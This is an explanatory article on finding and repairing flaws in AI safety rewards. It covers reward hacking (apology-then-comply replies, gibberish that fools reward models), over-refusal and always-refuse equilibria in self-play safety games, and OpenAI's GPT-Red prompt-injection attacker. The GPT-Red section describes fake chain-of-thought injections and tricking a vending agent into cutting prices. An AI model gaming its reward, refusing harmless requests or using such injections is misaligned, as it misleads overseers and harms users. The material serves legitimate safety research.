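# Using populations of strong attackers to find and repair flaws in a safety reward

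## What a safety reward is and how an attacker can expose its flaws

A safety reward is a score that developers use to train an AI model to behave more safely. For a chatbot, which runs on a large language model (a neural network that writes text one fragment, or token, at a time), safe behavior mostly means declining to give harmful help while still answering harmless requests. Nobody has fully specified safe behavior, so the score only approximates what its designers want, and a model that trains hard on it can learn to score well in ways they would reject. Researchers look for those ways with attackers, which are models or search procedures that are themselves scored on making something fail.

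In *AlphaAlign*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained language models of roughly three and seven billion parameters with a simple safety reward that runs two checks on each reply. The first checks that the reply has the right layout, a passage of reasoning about safety followed by an answer. The second searches the answer for about twenty phrases typical of refusals, such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an AI". Let $V_f$ be 1 if the layout is right and 0 otherwise, let $V_r$ be 1 if the answer contains a refusal phrase and 0 otherwise, and let $r_f$ and $r_a$ be the points attached to the two checks. A reply to a harmful request earns $r_f V_f + r_a V_r$, and a reply to a harmless one earns $r_f V_f - r_a V_r$. The minus sign is meant to discourage over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

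Suppose a model answers a harmful request with an apology and "I cannot", then gives the instructions anyway. The answer contains a listed phrase, so $V_r = 1$ and the reply gets full marks. A reply that talks the person out of the plan without using a listed phrase gets nothing for its answer. The designers meant to reward withholding harmful help, but the formula rewards the wording that usually accompanies a refusal. This is a reward flaw, meaning a case or class of cases in which the reward scores worse conduct above better conduct. The apology followed by instructions is an exploit, a concrete output that earns a high score because of the flaw. The formula alone is enough to establish the flaw, but not whether training would ever lead a model to write such replies.

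Models can write replies that open with a refusal and then give the harmful content. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a coding model further on harmful examples and then gave it 110 harmful requests. It replied this way to 83 of them. For 32 of the requests, the model gave a refusal opening a probability of at least 90 per cent, yet 22 of those replies still went on to the harmful content. Harmful training data caused this behaviour, though, and no safety reward was involved.

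Replacing the phrase list with a neural network may not remove the flaw. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) studied safety guards, which are classifiers that label replies harmful or unharmful. They added a refusal sentence to the start of each of 282 harmful replies and left the rest unchanged. For 37.72 per cent of the replies, at least one of three such sentences switched the verdict of one guard, WildGuard-7B, from harmful to unharmful. Three control sentences, including one about the capital of France, did so for 0.71 per cent. The likely cause is the guard's training data, which contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labelled "unharmful". Two guards whose training data covered a wider range of safe replies switched their verdicts about 5 per cent of the time, close to their rates with control sentences. Feng and colleagues tested the guards only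 as classifiers, but other researchers use the same guards to supply training rewards.

A model trained on a reward that favours refusals may first learn a cruder exploit. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models that answer questions about images, using a reward that depended only on the form of the output and strongly favoured refusals. A much larger model that played no part in the reward judged the outputs. The smallest model, with two billion parameters, learned to refuse harmless requests. Its reward rose during training while its judged quality fell by 0.98 points on a ten-point scale, and the judge classed 42.6 per cent of its outputs as reward hacking. At 32 billion parameters that share was 18.3 per cent, but the judge still rated 54.9 per cent of outputs worse than those from before training. A reward that also compared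 the reply with a reference answer raised average quality at every size. This is the most direct evidence of the four, though the judge was also a model.

### How training on a reward works

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score. The model in training, which researchers call the policy, writes several replies to the same prompt, and the reward gives each a number $R_i$. In a widely used method, group relative policy optimisation, each reply then gets an advantage

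$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation run over the replies to that prompt. The update makes the tokens of above-average replies more probable and those of below-average replies less so. Only differences in score count, and the reason for a difference doesn't enter the calculation. An exploit therefore has no effect on training until the policy happens to write it. After that, the mechanism that teaches good conduct makes the exploit more frequent.

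The number can come from a verifier, which is a program or a set of tests. AlphaAlign's phrase search is one, and so is a script that compares a mathematical answer with the correct one. It can also come from a reward model, a neural network that has learned from human or AI judgements. The usual training data are preference pairs: a prompt $x$ with a better reply $y^+$ and a worse reply $y^-$. Training adjusts the network to make

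$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

small, where $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. This teaches the network to rank replies like those in its data. On replies unlike any of them it extrapolates, and it may do so badly.

Many safety rewards combine several components. The one in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) uses a moderation classifier's harmfulness score for harmful prompts and a general-purpose reward model's score for harmless ones, then multiplies the result by a format check. The reward specification consists of the rules, the learned models, the tests, and the formula that combines them, and any of these can contain a flaw.

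Developers usually also charge the policy for drifting away from the model it started as. With this charge, the KL penalty (after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another), training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the starting model and $\beta$ the price of drift. If the starting model gave a token a probability of 0.005 and the policy now gives it 0.5, writing that token costs $\beta \log 100$, or about $4.6\beta$. Bizarre text becomes expensive, which helps against over-optimisation, the stage of training at which a rising score no longer means better conduct. An exploit that the starting model already writes readily, such as a blanket refusal, costs very little.

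### When a reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the average score that a policy earns on the proxy (the reward in use) and $J_2(\pi)$ its average on the true reward (what the designers want). The two rewards are hackable if some pair of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ satisfies

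$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. The paper's example is a robot cleaning a house with three rooms that matter equally. If the robot earns a point only for the attic, it scores higher by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one. If it earns points for the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible, even though the reward still omits the kitchen. An incomplete reward can therefore be harmless, as long as what it leaves out never outweighs what it counts.

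The refusal reward fails this test. Suppose one policy cleanly refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and openly complies with the other 10, while a second policy starts all 100 replies with an apology and then complies. The phrase check counts 90 refusals for the first policy and 100 for the second, but a judge who reads each reply to the end counts 90 safe replies for the first and none for the second.

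Almost every reward is hackable under this definition. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the policy may be any randomised rule for choosing actions, a pair of rewards is unhackable only in trivial cases, where both rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same value. A policy's average score is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. Randomised policies can shift those frequencies slightly in any feasible direction, so unless the two sums always rise together, some small shift raises one and lowers the other. Non-trivial unhackable pairs do exist when the choice is among a finite set of policies, as with the robot. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative because a pair counts as hackable if a bad change of policy exists, even if training would never make that change.

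A later definition, from *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024), covers proxies that correlate with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour. Such a proxy is hackable if optimising it leaves the true reward lower than at the start. In the notation of *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), the condition is $J_r(\pi^*_{\tilde r}) < J_r(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where $\pi^*_{\tilde r}$ is the policy that does best on the proxy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting policy. This definition is closer to what a developer fears, but the older one is more useful for finding flaws, because an attacker can search for a pair of behaviours that the proxy ranks in the wrong order, and a person can check the pair.

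### Attacks on the policy and attacks on the reward

Some attackers write prompts, and they succeed when the policy misbehaves. The largest example is OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which trained an attacker model to plant text in a file or web result that a defender model reads while working. The attacker earns reward when the planted text causes a valid failure, such as leaking simulated private data, and the defender earns reward for resisting and finishing its task. OpenAI used the attacker in training GPT-5.6.

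Other attackers write responses, and they succeed when the reward gives a bad response a high score. They don't need access to the policy that the reward will later train. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, trained a language model to write responses that would score highly after their tokens went through a fixed scrambling. The reward model they attacked ranked first on a public benchmark. The resulting gibberish scored 43.78 on average, against 17.48 for answers by GPT-5 and −3.42 for random tokens. The reward model therefore gives most gibberish a low score, but the attacker found some that it scores above GPT-5's answers. This reward model judged general quality rather than safety, and the attacker trained without a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting away from its starting point. A policy trained with that penalty would have trouble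 reaching such text, so the result is better evidence of a flaw in the reward than of what training would produce.

A jailbreak, a prompt that gets the policy to give harmful help, may reflect a flaw in the policy or in the reward. The reward may correctly score the harmful reply low, but the policy may never have met such a prompt in training, or training may have stopped too early. To find out, one has to score the reply with the reward model, as Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) do in *ARES*, a system that attacks the policy and the reward model together. A low score points to the policy, while a high score shows a reward flaw, even if the policy would never have written the reply by itself.

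Prompt-writing attackers can also miss reward flaws because the reward model itself defines which replies count as safe. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, describe a game in which a guard model such as WildGuard labels the defender's reply, and the attacker gains what the defender loses on harmfulness. They prove that at equilibrium (where neither side can do better by changing only its own play) the defender answers every prompt safely, meaning that the reward model gives each reply a score of at least zero.

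If the defender in this game responds with an apology followed by instructions and the guard labels the response unharmful, the defender wins the point and the attacker loses it. Training therefore steers the attacker away from the prompts that expose the flaw. The defender may also earn the game's separate reward for refusing harmful requests, because the guard can mistake such a response for a refusal. In tests by Feng and colleagues, when a refusal sentence switched WildGuard's harm verdict, it also switched the guard's label from compliance to refusal 61.6 per cent of the time. Finding such a flaw requires a judge separate from the reward, either a person or a model, to decide whether the conduct was actually unsafe.

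### The proposal to search for reward flaws

The idea of using attackers to find flaws in the reward goes back at least to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda written mostly at DeepMind. It mainly proposed learning a reward model from a user's feedback while training an agent on it. In earlier experiments on Atari games, an agent trained against a frozen reward model kept raising its score on that model while its score in the game collapsed. Leike and colleagues thought such exploitation was possibly the greatest weakness of their approach.

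One remedy they listed was adversarial training, which until then had mostly meant training image classifiers on slightly altered pictures. Nobody had a general definition of a slight alteration for other kinds of input. They suggested training agents to look for weaknesses in the reward model and opportunities for reward hacking, much as a company's red team looks for holes in its security. The user would review what the agents found and add it to the feedback data, and the reward model would keep learning from that data.

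They reported no experiment on this, and they worried that even if the method worked, it "might push the data requirements beyond affordable limits". The worry is reasonable. Someone has to judge each behaviour the attacker finds, which can be hard because a loophole and a brilliant unexpected solution both look like a high score earned in a strange way. If the reward model generalises poorly from the corrections, the user has to keep supplying them.

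Later systems have models do the labelling. In ARES, the attacking model writes a harmful reply and a preferred safe one along with each prompt, so each flaw it finds comes with a preference pair, and a classifier filters the prompts. This takes far less effort than a user's review, but a mistake shared by the labelling model and the reward model can go undetected.

A developer who wants to carry out the proposal on a safety reward has these jobs, in roughly this order:

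1. Inspect the reward on paper for conduct it pays for by mistake.
2. Attack it with models trained for the purpose.
3. Diversify the attackers, so that they don't all find the same flaw.
4. Diagnose each failure as the reward's fault, the policy's or both.
5. Repair the reward.
6. Re-test it with attackers that played no part in the repair.
7. Train the policy on it, with limits on how far the score may be pushed.

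## Working out on paper what the reward permits

A reward specification is a formula, so a developer can work out some of what it favours before training any attacker. Using game theory, the developer writes down what each side can do and the reward each side gets from each outcome, then looks for an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues proved their safety result for the Self-RedTeam game this way. Later papers pointed out that a defender that refuses everything can also be at equilibrium.

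### The game and its payoffs

Each round starts from a seed, a short harmful or harmless request. The attacker rewrites it, disguising a harmful request or making a harmless one look like a jailbreak. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt and replies. One language model plays both roles under different instructions, reasoning in private before it writes in each role. WildGuard then labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal.

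The defender gains $a$ points for a harmless reply and loses $a$ for a harmful one. It gains $b$ points for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses $b$ for the opposite choice. The attacker receives the negative of the total, so this part of the game is zero-sum. Further terms reward both roles for keeping to a format and reward the attacker for preserving the seed's intent.

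| Defender's reply | Payoff on a harmful prompt | Payoff on a harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, labelled a refusal | $a+b$ | $a-b$ |
| Safe, labelled an answer | $a-b$ | $a+b$ |
| Harmful, labelled an answer | $-a-b$ | $-a+b$ |
| Harmful, labelled a refusal | $-a+b$ | $-a-b$ |

If $a = b$, an apology followed by harmful instructions earns 0 on a harmful prompt when the guard labels it both harmful and a refusal. A safe reply that steers the person elsewhere without refusing also earns 0. On a harmless prompt, a refusal and a harmful answer tie in the same way. If $b$ is larger than $a$, the harmful reply scores higher in both comparisons, and the formula has a reward flaw. Setting $a$ above $b$ makes the harmful reply score lower in both, as it should, and the table is enough to show this.

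The table also has no reward for quality. Gibberish in reply to a harmless prompt is neither harmful nor a refusal, so it should receive the full $a+b$. Liu and colleagues saw quality fall when they trained on the game alone. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction-following, dropped from 36.9 to 21.0 per cent. When they mixed in ordinary training on the original model's own answers, the rate was 38.1 per cent. A run without private reasoning scored 37.7 per cent under the same game rewards, so the reward allowed the decline but probably didn't cause it alone.

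With that extra training, Self-RedTeam made all five models that Liu and colleagues tested more resistant to attack. On adversarial prompts from the WildJailbreak collection, the attack success rate against the 14-billion-parameter model fell from 74.2 to 37.2 per cent. Training the same model against fixed attacks lowered the rate only to 50.5 per cent. After Self-RedTeam training, the model still answered 96.9 per cent of harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks, down from 99.2 per cent before.

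Since a guard model supplied the reward, these gains could partly reflect the guard's own errors. Liu and colleagues report that success rates also fell under other judges. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) also tested the released seven-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4o judging whether replies were harmful. Attack success fell from 31.6 to 16.8 per cent on HarmBench, a standard set of attacks, and from 38.6 to 22.0 per cent on WildGuardTest. On DAN, a set of prompts that tell the model to play a character without rules, it stayed at 36.3 per cent, whereas Liu and colleagues had measured a fall from 39.0 to 22.2. Most of the improvement therefore remains under a different judge, though perhaps not all of it.

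### Why the defender is safe at equilibrium

For their proof, Liu and colleagues simplify the payoffs. A harmful reply earns the defender −1, a safe reply earns between 0 and 1, and a refusal earns exactly 0. Suppose that at equilibrium some prompt still draws a harmful reply. If the attacker sent only this prompt, the defender would earn −1. The defender must therefore already earn −1 at equilibrium, since otherwise the attacker would gain by switching to this prompt. But the defender could earn 0 by refusing everything, so it would gain by switching, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

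The argument treats the reply to each prompt as fixed, but language models sample their replies. Wen, He and colleagues (2026) note in *MAGIC* that the guarantee then holds only on average. If a safe reply earns 0.5 and a harmful one earns −1, a defender could give a harmful reply to some prompt one time in three and still average 0 on it, since $\tfrac{2}{3}\times 0.5 - \tfrac{1}{3} = 0$. An attacker that already holds the defender to 0 on other prompts would gain nothing by sending that one.

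Wen and colleagues close the gap with a stricter kind of equilibrium, called subgame perfect, in which the defender must give the highest-scoring reply it can to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. A refusal guarantees at least 0, so at such an equilibrium the defender never gives a harmful reply. Neither theorem shows that training reaches an equilibrium.

### An equilibrium that refuses everything

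The proof depends on refusal as a fallback that always earns 0. In *The Attacker in the Mirror*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) show that the same assumption also allows an equilibrium in which the defender is useless because it refuses every prompt. If the attacker sends only prompts on which no answer can earn more than 0 on average, refusing is a best response, because answering gains nothing and risks −1. The attacker cannot improve either, since a defender that refuses everything earns 0 whatever the prompt.

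The opposite extreme is a defender that handles every harmful prompt safely and answers every harmless one as helpfully as possible. The attacker's best response is to send only harmful prompts, on which the defender can earn at most 0. This is also an equilibrium. It has the same value as the useless one because the two defenders differ only on harmless prompts, which neither attacker sends.

The objection is correct about the theorem, but it applies less directly to the reward that Liu and colleagues trained on. Under that reward, the defender earns $2b$ less for refusing a harmless prompt than for answering it. Half of the seeds are harmless, so a defender that always refuses keeps losing points. Subgame perfection also rules out "always refuse" wherever a safe answer earns more than a refusal, because the defender must then answer harmless prompts even if the attacker never sends them.

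Liu and colleagues defend the theorem differently. They treat the extra requirements, including that the defender must not refuse harmless requests, as limits on which policies each side may use, and they hold that the proof then applies unchanged. However, the proof seems to need a repair, because it has the defender switch to refusing everything, which the new limits forbid. A valid fallback would have to refuse harmful prompts and safely answer harmless ones, so the guarantee would assume that the defender can tell them apart.

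Some rewards don't even give credit for answering. In the self-play system of *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), a judge scores each reply's safety from 1 to 5 and gives the best score to refusal or safe redirection. A defender trained on that score alone gains nothing by answering anyone.

### What a refusal should cost

Whether a trained model will over-refuse depends on how the reward prices its uncertainty. Suppose the defender cannot tell whether a request is harmful. If it answers, the judge will call the answer harmful with probability $p$, in which case the defender earns −1. Otherwise it earns $g$ for a safe answer. Refusing earns 0. Answering is worth $(1-p)g - p$ on average, so refusing is better when

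$$p > \frac{g}{1+g}.$$

For $g = 0.5$ the threshold is one third. A model that maximises this reward would refuse a request with a 40 per cent chance of being harmful, even though it is more likely harmless than not.

Now charge the defender $c$ for refusing a harmless request. A refusal is a mistake with probability $1-p$, so it now earns $-c(1-p)$ on average. Refusing is better when

$$p > \frac{g+c}{1+g+c},$$

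which is one half for $g = c = 0.5$. For the request with a 40 per cent risk, answering is worth −0.1 and refusing −0.3, so the defender answers. In four such cases out of ten it causes harm. The charge makes the model no better at telling the requests apart. It only changes how many harmful answers the designer accepts in exchange for fewer refusals.

The threshold depends on $g$ and $c$ only through their sum. To make the model refuse whenever the risk exceeds 10 per cent, a designer needs $g+c$ to be one ninth. For Self-RedTeam's table, the same calculation gives a threshold of $b/(a+2b)$, which is again one third when $a = b$. Raising $a$ to $2b$ breaks the ties between harmful replies and safe ones, but it also lowers the threshold to one quarter, so the model refuses at a lower risk. The threshold stays below one half however large $b$ is. These figures assume that the judge labels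 every reply correctly and that training finds the optimum, so they describe what the reward favours and don't predict a model's refusal rate.

Unlike the bonus $g$, the charge also stops "always refuse" from being an equilibrium in a zero-sum game. Against a defender that refuses everything, an attacker earns 0 without the charge, but with it the attacker earns $c$ by sending a harmless prompt. Training therefore pushes the attacker towards harmless requests that the defender wrongly refuses. An attacker searches only for errors that earn it points. If only harmful replies earn points, a reward that is too strict will pass every attack, and its fault will show up only when people complain about refusals. Attackers will find that fault only if they earn points for provoking refusals of harmless requests.

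Another way to deal with refusals is to stop adding helpfulness to the safety reward. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with Self-RedTeam, proposes considering only defenders that never fail on safety, then choosing the one with the highest worst-case helpfulness on harmless conversations. In the example above, banning failures sets the threshold at zero, so the defender must refuse any request that carries any risk. How helpful it can be then depends on how much it knows. The paper studies requests that are innocent in one conversation but complete a harmful plan in another. It proves that a defender that sees only the current prompt cannot both avoid every failure and help with such a request. The setting also exposes a flaw in any reward that scores replies one at a time, because each reply in the harmful conversation can earn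 the maximum score.

### One model in both roles

*The Attacker in the Mirror* also objects to having one model play both sides. Let $\theta$ be the model's weights, $y_A$ the attacker's prompt, $y_D$ the defender's reply and $r$ the defender's reward. Each round then changes the weights in the direction

$$r(y_A,y_D)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_D\mid y_A) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_A)\big).$$

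If the defence holds, $r$ is positive, and the update makes the safe reply more probable and the failed attack less so. If the attack succeeds, the signs reverse. Two separate models would get the same adjustments, but here both adjustments change the same weights, so a step that improves the defence also alters the attacker. La Malfa and colleagues argue that the model settles on attacks it can already defend against. Their algebra shows that the roles can interfere, but not how much or in which direction, so the case for separating them depends on experiments.

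To fix this, La Malfa and colleagues freeze the original model and train two small sets of additional weights, called LoRA adapters, one for each role. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the adapters add about 2 per cent to the number of weights. The researchers gave attackers 100 harmful requests to disguise and had GPT-5.4 judge whether the target gave substantive harmful help. Against the original three-billion-parameter model, attackers with their own adapter succeeded 35 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for Self-RedTeam's attackers. At seven billion parameters, the figures were 24 and 9 per cent. When each method's attackers faced the other's defenders, the attackers with their own adapter succeeded 17 per cent of the time at three billion parameters and 18 per cent at seven billion, while Self-RedTeam's succeeded 6 per cent of the time at both sizes.

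Stronger attackers did not reliably produce safer defenders. At three billion parameters, attack success on WildGuardTest fell to 12.2 per cent with separate adapters and 23.4 per cent with a shared model. Results were mixed at seven billion, and at 14 billion the shared model did better on five of seven measures of how models handle harmful requests. Some adapter runs also collapsed into nonsense, such as endless exclamation marks. The comparison varies both the separation of roles and the training method, because Self-RedTeam retrains all the weights while the new method trains only adapters. It supports separate roles as a way to get stronger attacks, especially from small models, but is weaker evidence of why those attacks are stronger.

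### Swapped payoffs and pairwise comparisons

In AdvGame, Paulus and colleagues use two separate models for the attacker and defender. They also drop the zero-sum payoff, because an attacker that earns whatever the defender loses can win by getting the defender to write gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good way of declining. Instead, the attacker is rewarded when the defender complies on a harmful seed or avoids answering on a harmless one. These are the defender's own criteria, swapped between the two kinds of seed. Gibberish earns the attacker nothing in either case.

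The argument is sound for a reward that measures quality, but it applies to Self-RedTeam only on harmful prompts, where a defender that outputs gibberish loses the points for refusing. On a harmless prompt, gibberish earns the defender full marks (see the table above), so an attacker gains nothing from provoking it.

AdvGame also replaces scores with comparisons. A judge model sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one, $y_w$, over the worse, $y_l$. Training then makes

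$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

small, which raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse, measured against the starting model. Paulus and colleagues argue that language models are poor at giving consistent absolute scores but better at choosing between two replies, so comparisons leave less room for reward hacking.

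They tested this on the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model by changing one part of the system at a time, and used GPT-4o to judge the results. The figures are attack success rates in per cent.

| Version of AdvGame | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Attacker learns the format but not to jailbreak | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Judge scores each reply separately | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
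| No averaging of recent models | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

With separate scores, rewards during training looked higher while GPT-4o rated the defender less safe, which is what reward hacking would look like. A smaller judge model also produced higher rewards, and Paulus and colleagues suspect the same cause. But each version's rewards came from a different judge, so higher rewards alone are weak evidence. The worse safety results are stronger evidence that comparisons help, although they don't show that the model was exploiting the judge.

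AdvGame normally generates its training text from a moving average of recent versions of each model, which keeps training steady. Removing that average did more damage than removing the comparisons. In a version trained with group relative policy optimisation, comparisons improved safety but made the model less useful. Paulus and colleagues do not claim that the advantage of comparisons holds universally.

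The evidence for the swapped payoffs is weaker, because none of these tests changes the payoffs alone. The nearest comparison is between Self-RedTeam and the version of AdvGame that uses scores. Attack success on HarmBench was 16.8 per cent for Self-RedTeam and 14.9 per cent for AdvGame, and on WildJailbreak it was 41.1 and 22.3 per cent. But the two systems also differ in their judges and in whether the roles share a model, so this comparison can't establish whether the gibberish argument, though plausible, is correct.

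Comparisons also inherit any mistake in the judge's instructions. Under AdvGame's published instructions for harmful requests, the judge rates both replies from 0 to 10 for how well they deflect, meaning that they engage with the person without giving the help requested. A flat refusal scores 3 to 5, and a reply that leaks "minor operational details while staying informative" scores 6 to 7. For a dangerous request, the leaking reply is worse than the refusal but scores higher, a flaw that anyone can find by reading the instructions. The low attack success rates suggest that the flaw did little damage in these runs, perhaps because a constructive redirection that leaks nothing scores 8 to 10.

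Rewarding attackers for provoking refusals didn't prevent over-refusal either. After AdvGame training, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 69.9 per cent of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, down from 98.8, while Qwen2.5-7B answered 94.4 per cent. Self-RedTeam also rewards attackers for provoking wrongful refusals, and its Llama model without private reasoning answered 52.8 per cent of these prompts. That model still answered 98.5 per cent of the harmless questions in XSTest, which merely contain alarming words, so it was refusing harmless prompts built like jailbreaks rather than refusing everything.

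In AdvGame's case, Paulus and colleagues suggest that the Llama attacker was too weak to write many convincing harmless prompts of that kind, so the defender rarely saw them in training and was rarely penalized for refusing them. They propose adding such prompts by hand. Using several attackers with different targets might also help, provided that at least one can write them.

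## Training attackers strong enough to find the flaws

When an attack fails, either the flaw isn't there or the attacker was too weak to find it. In their gibberish study, Zhang and colleagues gave a top-ranked reward model random strings of tokens, and none scored above GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Scrambled text from an attacker that had not yet trained scored above GPT-5's answer 1.1 per cent of the time. After training, all 800 of the attacker's test responses did. The reward model was the same throughout, so anyone who had stopped at random strings would have concluded that it handled gibberish well.

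Running a weak attacker more often doesn't rule out flaws that a better attacker could find. If 300 independent attacks all fail, one can be 95 per cent confident that this attacker succeeds less than about 1 per cent of the time, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. But the bound only holds for attacks produced in the same way, and a better attacker produces different ones.

OpenAI had a similar experience with fixed sets of known attacks. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a test in which data from connected apps contains malicious instructions. GPT-5.1 scored 0.649 on it and GPT-5.5 scored 1.000, the maximum. GPT-Red, the attacker model that OpenAI trained, still found working attacks against GPT-5.5.

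An attacker's strength comes from training, repeated queries to its target, knowledge of how the score is calculated, and compute. To measure the value of queries, Wallace and colleagues gave the same untrained attacker an equal number of them under two conditions. It either wrote all its attacks independently or sent them one at a time, reading each result before writing the next. The attacker broke the defender on more tasks when it could read each result first, and this advantage grew with the number of queries.

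The score shows an attacker which attempts came close. GPT-Red has access to the defender's actions, the verdicts of judge models and often the probabilities the defender gave to its tokens. The gibberish attacker received only a number for each response, which was enough. Some attackers even read a verifier's source code.

Training GPT-Red took roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. In separate tests before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours (about 80 years on a single GPU) to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across many harmful requests.

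### How GPT-Red trains

GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection, which means getting a model to follow instructions it should ignore. In a direct injection, a user writes a message meant to override the developer's instructions. In an indirect one, the instructions are in material the model reads while working, such as an email or a web page.

OpenAI built most of the training tasks from ordinary ones, such as browsing and coding, by letting the attacker change part of what the defender reads. The attacker may replace one search result, for instance, but it can't change the search tool. Each round of training has seven steps:

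1. The system picks a task and a defender.
2. It chooses where the attack will go and what the attacker must achieve, such as making the defender delete a directory or send a key to an outside address.
3. The attacker drafts attacks, tries them on the defender, revises them and submits one. The trial runs are then discarded.
4. Automatic checks decide whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns zero.
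5. The system inserts the attack, and the defender carries on from that point.
6. The attacker earns reward for achieving its goal, and the defender for resisting and finishing its original task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The third step lets the attacker search by writing a program that sends many variants to the defender at once. The attacker learned to search methodically. In one task, the defender had to keep a PIN secret, and the attacker found it by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible values.

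The sixth step deals with over-refusal. A defender that stops work whenever it meets something odd would resist most injections, but it would fail the user's task and lose reward. The attacker's and defender's rewards are therefore usually not exact opposites, except in many of the direct-injection tasks, where a program checks whether the defender broke a rule.

### One attacker, many defenders

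To test whether the attacker needs to train, Wallace and colleagues ran smaller experiments with direct injections. They trained a small GPT-5 model as the defender against each of three attackers: a frozen one, a frozen one that could query the defender, and one that trained alongside the defender. The defender that faced the third attacker improved fastest on held-out attacks and ended up the most robust.

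Its attacker kept changing strategy. The attack success rate dipped whenever the defender learned to resist one approach, then recovered as the attacker found another. The attacker began with crude attempts to override the developer's instructions and later used more elaborate attacks. In one of these, which Wallace and colleagues call a fake chain of thought, the planted text imitates the defender's private reasoning. The defender then treats the attacker's instruction as a conclusion it has already reached.

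The attacker also seems to have gained general skill. Later versions were better than earlier ones at breaking almost every version of the defender. When Wallace and colleagues trained only the attacker and left the defender unchanged, the attacker improved mainly against that defender, did worse against others and was more likely to settle on one kind of attack.

Even when both sides trained, an attacker facing a single defender often still settled on a narrow class of attacks, so Wallace and colleagues added more defenders, especially ones that resisted different kinds of attack. In one run, an early version of GPT-Red trained against nine frozen defenders. The researchers then took the attacks that had worked on each defender and tried them on the other eight. The attacks did not always work, which suggests that the attacker had learned to probe each defender and tailor its attack, rather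 than finding one attack that worked on all of them.

GPT-Red's population consists of defenders that all face one attacker, and much of the variety in the attacks comes from the variety of defenders. A developer who attacks a single safety reward has only one target, and the single-defender runs suggest that a lone attacker would then tend to find the same few flaws repeatedly. The developer would therefore need another source of variety.

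### How strong GPT-Red is, and what it did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-Red: Unlocking Self-Improvement for Robustness* (2026) compares GPT-Red with people on tasks from a public prompt-injection competition held in late 2025, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for the human attackers. Part of the gap comes from being able to query the defender. GPT-5.5, which was not trained as an attacker, roughly matched the people when it wrote a single attack without any queries, and did much better when it could query. Wallace and colleagues point out that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

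A second comparison shows more clearly what training adds. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 used the same tools to attack a coding agent in ten data-theft scenarios. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red succeeded in harder ones. GPT-Red also attacked a real vending-machine agent in OpenAI's office after practising on a simulation of it. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order.

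OpenAI then added GPT-Red's attacks to the training of GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues put the weaker half of one set of attacks into training and kept the stronger half for testing. On this and other held-out tests, the trained model resisted between just over 50 and 89 per cent of attacks. It resisted 95.9 per cent of fake chain-of-thought attacks, compared with 5.2 per cent for GPT-5.1, which had been trained to resist injections but without a strong automated attacker.

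GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, failed on about 0.05 per cent of direct injections in the final tests against GPT-Red. Indirect injections worked more often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives success rates of 3.77 per cent against Sol and, for the smaller models, 3.32 per cent against Terra and 2.94 per cent against Luna.

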